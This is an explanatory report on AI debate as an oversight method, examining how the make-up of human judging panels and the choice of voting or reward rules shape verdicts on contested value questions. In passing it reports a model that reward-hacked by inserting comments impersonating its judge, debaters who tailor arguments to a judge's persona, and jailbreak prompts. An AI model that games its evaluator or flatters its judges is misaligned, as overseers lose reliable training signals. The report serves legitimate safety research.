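# Who should judge AI debates about values: the make-up and legitimacy of human panels

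## How AI debate relies on human judges

AI debate is a method for training AI systems, or for checking their work, in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Three OpenAI researchers proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) to address a problem with supervising AI. Developers commonly train AI systems by showing people some outputs and asking which is better, which works as long as people can tell. Few people could check ten thousand lines of code, or a medical recommendation that draws on two hundred studies. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such work "scalable oversight". The idea behind debate is that someone who would never have found a flaw may still recognise it when a rival system points it out.

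The judge's verdict is also the training signal, so training strengthens whatever behaviour won. If the question is whether a proof contains an error, it matters little which competent judge reads the debate. But sensible people disagree about whether a chatbot should help a worried father read his sixteen-year-old daughter's private messages, and many will still disagree after hearing the best case for each side. A developer who collects verdicts from a panel of human judges may then get a split result, and a different panel might have split the other way.

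### The debate game

In its simplest version the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training pushes both towards play that wins more often.

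Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge knew neither fact beforehand and only had to weigh them once the debaters raised them. The debaters didn't have to list every consideration for and against, because a single line of argument between two strong opponents is evidence of how the other lines would have gone.

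In the original design, debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Later experiments often change this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, the researchers assigned each debater a statement and forbade it to concede. The debaters argue during training. Afterwards, the developer can stop the game at step two and use the answer, so the judges influence answers that no judge reads.

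Debate is worth using only if honesty wins. The central claim of the 2018 proposal is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to make a false statement fit everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one place where it fails. If the claim holds, two well-matched debaters should reach an equilibrium (a point where neither gains by changing strategy) at which both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, soon asked whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, restated it as a hypothesis to test by experiment, that debaters who play as well as possible, by giving the argument a human finds most convincing, will produce true and useful answers.

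A piece of theory shows how much weight the judge carries. Replace the human with a function H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements, and returns 1 if the first debater wins and 0 otherwise. With a single statement x, the first debater can win if ∃x H(q, x) = 1, that is, if some statement persuades the judge. Add a reply y and the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1: some statement persuades the judge whatever the opponent says back. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, even though H itself performs only quick checks. (PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.)

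"AI Safety via Debate" presents its complexity-theory result as an analogy, not a forecast about people. In the paper's one formal experiment, which was modest, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. In both the theory and the experiment, the judge stays fixed and each question has a right answer.

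### What the game asks of its judges

Real judges are less dependable than idealized ones, and Irving and Askell wrote their paper to persuade social scientists to study them. They describe debate as amplifying a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Judges who can follow arguments they could not have invented, and who drop a bias once someone points it out, reach better answers than they would have alone. But if judges like having their prejudices confirmed, training makes debaters increasingly skilled at confirming them.

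This suggests that debate corrects errors when the judge's ability is above some threshold and makes them worse when it is below. Irving and Askell say that the threshold is only an intuition. The range of ability between these two outcomes could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. No one knows whether ordinary people are above or below it.

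Irving and Askell hope that, in the best case, researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". Their model is the superforecasters of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, did so for years, and improved with practice and in teams. The 2018 paper had suggested simpler aids, such as a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges or extra weight for those who judge better. Drawing on Condorcet's jury theorem, Irving and Askell warn that voting makes weakly good judgement strong but weakly bad judgement worse.

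Judges can also fail for mundane reasons, such as misunderstanding the question. In one informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson, who picked the liar because of such a misunderstanding. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected it. In the next trial, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout.

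Irving and Askell discuss alignment (getting an AI system to do reliably what people want) mainly for the values of one person, which limits how far their argument applies to panels. They chose this focus because the single-person case is already hard, though they consider the group case important. They expect that individuals and cultures would still disagree about which actions are good even if people had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and no biases, a condition close to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They advise caution in such cases. A system that recognises a dispute between people can look for an action that is reasonable on every side's view, or hand the question back for more human deliberation. Inaction is usually a safe fallback, since it matches the world as it would be without powerful AI.

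That advice suits a system that is about to do something drastic. It helps less with the chatbot and the worried father. Refusing him favours the daughter's privacy. Laying out both views and leaving the choice to him is also a policy, and some judges would mark it down as evasive, so somebody still has to decide which reply to reward.

### Why questions of value differ

Researchers can test a judge of factual debates by picking questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, then counting how often the judge reaches the right answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did this with COVID-19 claims that were disputed but had known answers, and reported 70.1% accuracy for its human judges.

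The father's question has none. Irving and Askell list several possible ways to filter for good judges, such as comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, with those of people who had more time to think, or with known expert judgement. On a factual question, each of these is a rough stand-in for the truth. On a contested value question, comparison with other judges screens out people who hold minority views, and comparison with experts measures agreement with whichever experts the developer chose. Irving and Askell also warn that a filter can bias the choice of judges, and that experimenters need some source of truth to find out whether a filter works. It is hard to separate a judge's skill from their moral outlook by looking at the verdict. A judge who votes for the father may have missed the strongest point for the daughter, or may have understood it and given it less weight.

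Researchers can partly separate a judge's mistakes from her values. Most debates about values contain factual claims, and a judge who believes an invented statistic has made a mistake whatever her values. Researchers could also check whether her verdict changes when the debaters swap speaking order. Irving and Askell describe a debate over whether to call back a job applicant. Nobody knows for certain whether a given applicant deserves the call, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on whether the name sounds White or African American, so a judge whose verdicts change with the name is making a mistake. These tests catch carelessness and some prejudice, but they cannot settle how much weight to give a teenager's privacy against a parent's fear.

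The hypothesis about honesty also changes meaning. A debater can still expose a lie when the father's debate depends on facts, such as how often this kind of monitoring prevents harm. But if the debate depends on how much weight to give each consideration, both debaters can be honest throughout, and one still has to win. In the notation above, the two judges now have different functions, H₁ and H₂, and neither need contain a mistake. Perfect play can lead to one answer under H₁ and the other under H₂, so making the debaters stronger does not remove the difference.

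Irving and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty in 2018. They wrote that it is easy to doubt that debate works for complex moral questions while believing that it works for telling a cat from a dog in a hidden picture. They asked whether debate could talk people out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. Most people will grant that some sentiments, such as approval of slavery, are wrong, but in the father's case the judges disagree about which sentiment is the wrong one.

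*AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. It treats "plural and contested values" as separate from biased and context-sensitive judgement. The other three are limited attention and throughput, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limits on what non-experts can verify.

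Separating error from disagreement is useful because methods that reduce one may not reduce the other. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes to study whether it helps to pool several raters' judgements, weight them by confidence, or let raters talk before they decide. It explicitly assumes that the outputs being judged have a quality that someone could in theory know. Without that assumption, pooling instead balances the raters' outlooks, and the balance depends on who the raters are.

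### Who does the judging in 2026

Most debate training now uses an AI model as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run at Google DeepMind, intended to reduce reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. One model played both roles, solving competition-style mathematics problems as "Alice" and attacking the solutions as "Bob". A weaker model, left unchanged throughout, decided whether Alice was right.

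When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and her accuracy rose and then fell. With Bob, the judge took much longer to be fooled. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. Debate needed a word limit to achieve this, because in early trials without one, Bob won almost every time by writing more.

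The judge model voted eight times on each debate, and Alice's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes out of eight gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Because one model cast all eight votes, a split vote is closer to one person answering eight times than to a panel of eight people disagreeing.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper, explain that people do not judge the debates because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which nobody can read at the speed of training. They think people should instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. Some theoretical work, such as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), still describes debate as a game that a human judges. Irving and colleagues had already suggested that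 models which predict human verdicts could judge most debates, because they expected human time to be too expensive. Those models would have learned from people who had judged debates, whereas Google DeepMind used a publicly available model unchanged.

No published run appears to have trained debaters on the verdicts of human panels in debates about values. Existing runs use questions with right answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had debaters argue over questions about a story that the judge could not fully see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a source of reward labels in code and logic, and they warn against assuming that their result carries over to fuzzier subjects. Kenton and colleagues share this doubt because, without an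 objective truth to anchor the verdict, it may be much harder for a model judge to tell sound reasoning from flattery.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) comes closer to the subject of this report. The researchers used subjective questions and gave the judges personas. The debating models tended to prefer the side that matched the judge's persona over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. If the same tendency appears in training, the judge's outlook will shape the arguments as well as the verdict.

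Human panels would mostly influence debates indirectly, through a judge model. A developer could collect a panel's verdicts on a few thousand debates and train the model to predict them, or ask the panel for principles and write those into the model's instructions. The developer could also show the same debates to the panel and the model and measure how often they agree, as Irving and colleagues had proposed for their reward predictors. The panel would still be just as important. Irving and Askell thought that training might need thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. A model that stands in for a far smaller panel applies whatever outlook it learned from those people to every debate they never saw. Even if a developer consults no panel, the judge model will favour some answers over others.

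Three kinds of panel are serious candidates to judge these debates. A representative sample of the public would match a named population on characteristics such as age, region and political outlook, so that its verdicts would split roughly as that population's would. A panel of professional ethicists may be better at telling good moral arguments from bad ones, because its members study them. A panel from the affected communities would include the people whose interests a given AI behaviour affects most. In the father's case, these are parents and teenagers, though most recruiters would be less comfortable recruiting teenagers.

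## How a divided panel becomes a training signal

A dying patient asks a medical chatbot how long she has to live, but her family wants to keep the prognosis from her. Two debaters argue over what the chatbot should do, one for "tell" (answer X) and the other for "withhold". The panels and percentages below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the disagreement is real. In *Inpatient end-of-life care delivery*, a study of Canadian hospitals, palliative care professionals told patients of sound mind their prognosis if asked, while South Asian family caregivers expected staff to conceal it.

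Suppose each judge has one of two outlooks. Autonomy-first judges give most weight to the patient's right to know about her own life, and family-first judges give most weight to the family's role in protecting her. Judges who share an outlook may still vote differently. An autonomy-first judge may vote against telling the patient out of respect for her choices. One physician in the Canadian study, for example, thought it was probably unethical to force information on a patient who had chosen to receive it through a relative. A family-first judge may vote to tell because this patient asked. Suppose, then, that 80% of autonomy-first judges and 30% of family-first judges vote "tell" after the debate.

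### The verdict split

Write w for the share of autonomy-first judges on the panel, and p₁ and p₂ for the rates at which autonomy-first and family-first judges back "tell" after the debate. The verdict split, S, is the share of the whole panel that backs "tell":

S = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂

Suppose autonomy-first judges make up 50% of a lay panel, 80% of a panel of ethicists and 20% of a panel from the affected community. Support for "tell" is then 55% on the lay panel, 70% among the ethicists and 40% on the affected community's panel. The affected community's majority differs from the other two, even though all three panels read the same debate and no judge made a mistake.

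Going from a panel of only family-first judges to one of only autonomy-first judges raises the share choosing "tell" by p₁ − p₂, here 50 points. Replacing ten family-first judges in every hundred with autonomy-first ones therefore raises it by five points. The majority changes sides at w = (0.5 − p₂)/(p₁ − p₂) = 0.4, so any panel with more than 40% autonomy-first judges will choose "tell".

Now suppose the debate had brought the judges closer together, so that 60% of autonomy-first judges and 50% of family-first judges vote "tell". The panels' votes for "tell" become 55%, 58% and 52%, a majority in each, and the gap between the ethicists and the affected community shrinks from 30 points to six. A panel's composition predetermines its verdict only to the extent that judges with different outlooks still vote differently after the debate.

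The majorities can also agree even if the gap between the two outlooks doesn't narrow. If a debate moved the two rates to 95% and 45%, the gap would still be 50 points, but the splits would be 70%, 85% and 55%. S always lies between p₁ and p₂, so once both rates are above 50%, no mixture of the two outlooks can produce a majority for "withhold". The choice of panel can reverse a majority only when the two outlooks end up on opposite sides of 50%. The next section takes up the empirical question of how often that happens.

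For any number of outlooks, the formula is the sum of each group's share multiplied by its rate. It assumes that a judge votes the same way whoever else is on the panel, which is reasonable if judges read a transcript and vote alone. If they talk first, a family-first judge may vote differently among ethicists than among other families, and p₂ then depends on w.

### More judges or different judges

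A panel's split also varies by chance. If a developer draws n judges at random from a population whose split is S, the standard error of the panel's split (the typical chance deviation) is √(S(1 − S)/n). For a 55% split, that is about 14 percentage points with 12 judges and 1.6 with 1,000. A panel of 12 from this population would produce a majority for "withhold" about one time in four and a tie about one time in five. With 1,000 judges, that majority would occur less than once in a thousand draws.

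If the developer sets a quota of six judges of each outlook, the standard error falls slightly, from 14 points to about 12. The quota fixes the mix of outlooks, but chance still affects which individuals are on the panel.

In a small panel, it is hard to tell disagreement from error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined how people label social-media posts as hateful or merely offensive, using a dataset with three annotators per post. A 2–1 split could mean that the annotators distinguish hateful from offensive differently, or that one of them misread the post.

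Adding judges does not change the composition effect. As the panels grow, the ethicists' result settles at 70% and the affected community's at 40%. With 12 judges on each panel, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 19 points, so a 30-point difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 on each, the standard error is about two points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

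The same thing happens when a developer assigns only one judge to each debate. Over thousands of debates, training averages out the oddities of individual judges almost as well as if each debate had a large panel. But if four in five of those judges are autonomy-first, their shared outlook affects the results across all the debates and doesn't average out.

### From votes to a reward

The developer still has to turn the votes into something a system can train on. The simplest rule is a majority label, which records "tell" if more than half the panel chose it. One argument for majority voting is that, between two answers, it is the only rule that treats every voter alike, treats both answers alike, and always lets one changed vote break a tie. But it doesn't settle who gets a vote, and it discards the size of the majority, so the lay panel's 55% and the ethicists' 70% produce the same label.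 *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* suggests that discarding this kind of information makes models overconfident on the cases where people disagree, though its evidence covers one boundary in one dataset.

An average score preserves the size of the majority. The debater for "tell" receives 0.55, 0.70 or 0.40, depending on the panel, and its opponent receives the rest. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their debaters this way, but used repeated votes from one model instead of a panel. Each judge has an equal and small effect on the reward, and any change in the panel's composition changes it, whereas a majority label changes only when the panel crosses the 40% threshold.

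A developer could instead draw one judge at random and use her vote. The lay panel's verdict would then be "tell" 55% of the time. The expected reward is the same as under averaging, but the reward from each debate is much noisier.

The last option is to store the distribution, 55 to 45, or better still the rate for each outlook. The lay panel came out at 55% both when the outlooks stood at 80% and 30% and when they stood at 60% and 50%, so a developer who kept only the total could not tell a deeply divided panel from a mildly uncertain one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that if each person makes only one comparison, the data cannot distinguish a population in which nobody cares much from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to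 identify the different types of voter. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that when several replies to the same question are acceptable, some votes may record a forced choice between two answers the judge would accept.

Many developers use people's preferences to train a reward model, which they then use to train the system. The reward model gives each answer a numerical score, fitted so that the scores predict which answer people prefer. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer X to answer Y is σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a share S of a panel prefers X, the reward model would learn a score gap equal to the log-odds, ln(S/(1 − S)). For the three panels, this gap is about 0.20, 0.85 and −0.41.

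The next stage of training can magnify even a gap as small as 0.20. Halpern and colleagues give the standard result for training a system against a reward model while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where r is the answer's reward score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. The table applies this to a chatbot that initially tells and withholds equally often.

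| Panel | Verdict split for "tell" | Majority label | Score gap (log-odds) | Chatbot tells, β = 1 | Chatbot tells, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay panel | 55% | Tell | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| Ethicists | 70% | Tell | 0.85 | 70% | Over 99% |
| Affected community | 40% | Withhold | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |

With β at 1, the chatbot reproduces the panel's division of opinion. With β at 10, it behaves much as if it had learned from majority labels, even though the reward model recorded the splits correctly. A developer who wants the system to reflect a 55–45 division therefore has to consider how strongly the later training favors high-scoring answers, as well as how the votes were combined. Majority labels have a more extreme effect, because if every label for this question is "tell", the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite best score gap, and the gap grows until some other feature of training limits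 it.

Storing a distribution of scores postpones the choice of a rule for combining conflicting judgments. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) built reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. They trained the models on a dataset in which some people had compared chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no label showing which standard each person had used. The models' scores reflected this conflict. The observable features of a reply explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate halves.

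They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. One of the distributional models did worse, at 32.1%, when the researchers used its average score. Its rate fell to 13.4% only when they scored each reply near the bottom of its range, which penalises replies that some labellers would rate very badly. So the improvement came from applying a cautious rule to the stored distribution. In the prognosis case, a similar rule might mark down both "tell" and "withhold" and favour a reply that fewer judges object to, such as asking the patient how much she wants to know. The experiment concerned conflicting instructions to labellers, so it is only indirect evidence about conflicting moral outlooks.

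### Whom the debaters learn to persuade

When votes are used as rewards, the rule for combining them also affects which arguments are worth making. There are no published training runs on divided human panels, so what follows is reasoning about incentives.

On the ethicists' panel under majority labels, the debater for "tell" already has the votes of 80% of the autonomy-first judges, which is 64% of the panel. It would win even if every family-first judge voted against it, so it has no reason to address them. The family-first judges make up only a fifth of the panel, so its opponent also needs the votes of more than three-eighths of the autonomy-first judges. Both debaters will therefore argue about autonomy, for example about whether a patient who asks a chatbot late at night really wants the answer. For the same reason, both debaters will argue about what families owe each other when the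 panel is drawn from the affected community.

Averaging makes every vote count toward the score. If the debater for "tell" raised its support among the family-first ethicists from 30% to 80%, its score would rise by ten points, whereas a majority label would give it nothing extra. But a one-point gain among the autonomy-first ethicists raises the score four times as much as one among the family-first ethicists, so a debater with a limited number of words will use most of them on the larger group, unless the smaller group is much easier to persuade.

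A randomly drawn judge creates the same incentives as averaging, as long as the debaters don't know who the judge will be. If they can guess, they may side with the judge, as the models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tended to do.

If the panel's verdicts are stored as a distribution, the training signal depends on the rule the developer then applies. One possible rule rewards each debater according to its support in the group it persuaded least. The debater for "tell" would receive 0.30, from the family-first judges, and its opponent 0.20, from the autonomy-first ones. Both would have good reason to address the judges who disagree with them. But their rewards would no longer add up to a constant, so one debater's gain would no longer be the other's loss. The original argument for honesty in debate relied on that opposition, and it is an open question whether debaters would still be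 honest under this rule.

### What happens with more than two answers

A reward model learns from many debates, each comparing two answers, and has to score many answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the people making the comparisons disagree and the data do not record who they were, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. A developer who fits a reward model to a divided panel's judgments therefore adopts Borda count as a voting rule, often without meaning to.

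The Borda count and majority rule agree when there are two answers, but they can pick different winners when there are three. Suppose 55% of a panel ranks "tell" first, "ask the patient how much she wants to know" second and "withhold" last, while the other 45% ranks "ask" first, "withhold" second and "tell" last. "Tell" beats each rival by 55 to 45, so it wins under majority rule. Its Borda count, the average of its shares against each rival, is 55%. "Ask" gets 45% against "tell" and 100% against "withhold", so it wins the Borda count with 72.5%.

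Majority labels would reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that taking a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat head-to-head. They report that many prominent AI systems have used majority labels this way. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) can also determine which voting rule a reward model follows.

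The Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. This seems useful for an answer like "ask the patient", but a long-standing criticism is that the method also rewards blandness, so a chatbot that learned to hedge every hard question would score well.

It has two other weaknesses that matter for debate. First, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, judges can gain by misreporting their views. If the 55% who favour "tell" pretend to rank "ask" last, the Borda count for "ask" drops to 45%, "withhold" rises to 50%, and "tell" wins with 55%. Second, near-duplicate answers can change the result. If the candidate answers included nine rewordings of "tell" and one each of "ask" and "withhold", and judges were evenly divided between the rewordings, every version of "tell" would beat "ask" by 51% to 50.5%, even though no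 judge had changed her mind. Language models produce rewordings easily, so a developer has to watch the list of answers as well as the list of judges.

None of these rules measures how much a judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US form of aid for low-income students. Their mild preference outweighs the serious interest of the few who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

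*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes estimating strength of preference from how long people take to choose, and tests the idea on synthetic data and on choices involving trade-offs over time. A debate judge's response time would be harder to interpret because it would also depend on how fast she reads.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

An old argument for trusting large panels, whatever their individual members are like, comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, where one answer is correct, each voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and the votes are independent. As the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below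 one half. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and roughly 98% of the time with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, those figures are about 25% and roughly 2%.

In the affected community's panel, 40% backed "tell", so a random 11 of its members would produce a majority for "tell" about 25% of the time and for "withhold" about 75%. These figures hold whether or not there is a correct answer. Majority voting amplifies whatever lean a population has, so the theorem is a reason to trust the majority only if we also assume that the population leans towards the truth.

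The theorem assumes that the question has a true answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this the controversial philosophical premise of the whole approach, but adds that it is weaker than it may seem. A standard that a society has built for itself is enough, even without moral facts that hold independently of all human opinion, provided that the standard exists before the vote and does not depend on its outcome. For example, if a hospital's community had a settled norm about disclosure, judges could be right or wrong about what that norm requires.

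Even if the question has a correct answer, that doesn't help a developer choose between panels. If "tell" is correct, large panels of ethicists will almost always get this question right and large panels from the affected community will almost always get it wrong. If "withhold" is correct, the reverse is true. The votes are the same in both cases, so they don't show which population has the competence that the theorem requires. The developer would need other evidence about the answer or the judges. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), a mathematical treatment of how a judge should decide, likewise starts from a true state of affairs that determines which arguments the debaters have available.

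Jurors' votes may also not be independent, even on factual questions. Dietrich and List (2004) observe in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors in a courtroom all interpret the same body of evidence, so if it is misleading, it misleads them together. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit should expect the eleventh to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not change her expectation about the eleventh. Dietrich and List prove that as such a jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit.

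Judges who read the same debate can all be misled by the same flaw in it. If an ideal reader of the transcript would reach the right answer 80% of the time, and each of 11 judges has a 60% chance of interpreting it as that reader would, the majority is right about 65% of the time. It would be right about 75% of the time if the ideal reader were always right. Adding judges can't raise the figure above 80%. A developer could show different judges different debates on the same question, which would help to the extent that the debates don't share the same flaw.

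A shared outlook can also correlate judges' votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists shared concepts and perspectives, along with shared evidence, among the common causes of such correlation. Eight hundred judges who put autonomy first are likely to miss the same considerations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 800 independent assessments. Even someone who thinks the prognosis question has a correct answer therefore has a reason to mix outlooks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* mentions the hope that diverse juries could reduce the risk of dishonest debaters exploiting a systematic error in their judges, but notes that researchers have done little to test debate with several judges.

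All of this treats a vote as evidence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes this view from two others about the people whose judgements train AI systems. They may be an extension of the designers, in which case a panel should judge as the designers would, and a lack of diversity is not in itself a defect. Or they may have authority, in which case their votes count because they are entitled to a say. Representation is then a matter of fairness, and a panel of the affected community that voted 60–40 for "withhold" would keep its claim even if a panel of ethicists voted the other way.

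## How far panel make-up decides the verdict: experiments, juries and rating panels

The choice of panel can reverse a majority only if judges with different outlooks still vote differently after the debate. An experiment can measure this by asking judges for their answers before and after a debate, but no published experiment appears to have done so with human judges and questions of value. The human studies all use questions with known answers, so we can only infer what they imply for the worried father or the dying patient. They do measure how firmly judges hold on to their initial beliefs, and how much a panel's verdict changes when its members' beliefs change.

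### How far debate moves a judge

The fullest evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which collected judgments from 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people follow, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each participant first chose between two opposing general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that fly reliably at or above the speed of sound. This choice showed whether the participant's prior view was right or mistaken, and the researchers kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Each participant then answered a narrower question on the same topic, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them before changing its priorities. Someone who thinks such aircraft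 never existed is more likely to choose the research answer, but the link is loose. Across all topics, about two-thirds of the narrow answers matched the participant's general view.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the narrower question, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed. The judge read the exchange and answered again. Other participants had a "consultancy" session, in which a single AI system argues for whichever answer the researchers assign it, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Consultancy imitates ordinary training on human feedback, in which nobody argues the other side.

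Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 judges, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the opposite. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but the average confidence of its 80 judges rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

An appendix splits these results by prior view. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges whose prior view was right, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those whose prior view was mistaken. The gap between the groups shrank from about 42 points to about 26. Under the formula for a panel's verdict split, a big panel would have needed more than 72% of its members to have the right prior view to reach a correct majority before the debate, while 22% would have been enough after it.

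That last figure could easily change. The groups contained only 47 and 45 people, and neither group's improvement is statistically significant on its own once the researchers correct for the number of tests they ran. Judges who start at 20% also have more room to improve. If the true rate after debate among judges with mistaken prior views were 35% instead of 44%, which a sample of 45 can't rule out, the panel would need 43%, and if it were above 50%, any mixture would do.

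The researchers also tested whether reading a debate on one question helped some judges answer a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6% beforehand. The researchers take the similarity to 57.6% as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the plausible range runs from 49% to 67%, so there may be no benefit.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* covers a subject on which people had stronger views to begin with. The researchers screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who then judged disputed claims over 448 debate sessions. The debaters cited sources and the judges could question them. Judges with mainstream views improved from 64.2% to 71.1%, and sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. (The abstract gives improvements of 15.2 and 4.7 points for the two groups, but those figures are debate's lead over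 consultancy.)

The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debate, and both gained about seven points. Since there was hardly any gap for the debate to close, the similar gains don't show that prior views don't matter. Knowing that someone believes in masks doesn't tell you whether they will accept that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The groups could also have been equally accurate but wrong about different claims.

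In consultancy, where there is no opposing debater, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to about 56%, while that of sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Who was judging therefore made more difference, at least to accuracy, than it did in debate.

The COVID-19 results also suggest why moral verdicts might move less than factual ones. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence (up to 40 out of 100), 50.0% of those with moderate confidence, and 33.3% of those with high confidence (above 70). People probably hold their views about family duty or a patient's rights more firmly than their views about mirror-image molecules, which the 507-person experiment included because few participants would know about them.

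Debate may also help less on such questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tentatively suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to revise a belief the judge already holds. Learning that Concorde flew paying passengers gives a judge a new fact, but a family-first judge has probably already heard that the patient has a right to know. Many moral disputes rest partly on facts, though, and she may never have considered how often relatives misjudge what a patient wants to hear. On those points, debate could move her as much as it moved anyone in the experiments.

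### Panels that vote and panels that talk

The 507-person experiment simulated group votes rather than convening juries. It took 216 people who had each read a debate alone, put them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for any arrangement of human judges.

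Weighting contributed little. The scores of 65.3% and 62.5% differ by only two groups out of 72 (47 against 45), and the weighted rule was already two groups ahead before anyone had read a debate. Weighting by confidence makes sense when more confident judges are more accurate, as they were in this experiment. Judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was 85 or more. A value question may have no right answer. The extra weight would go to whoever feels surest, which could favour an outlook whose holders have fewer doubts.

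Before the debate, most members held the correct view in half of the 72 groups and a mistaken view in the other half. After the debate, 30 of the 36 groups with a correct majority chose the true answer, compared with 15 of the 36 with a mistaken majority. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the topics may explain some of it. Mistaken majorities are more likely on topics that most people get wrong, and the false side may be easier to argue on those topics.

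The table sets these results beside those for panels of AI judges from the same paper. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers.

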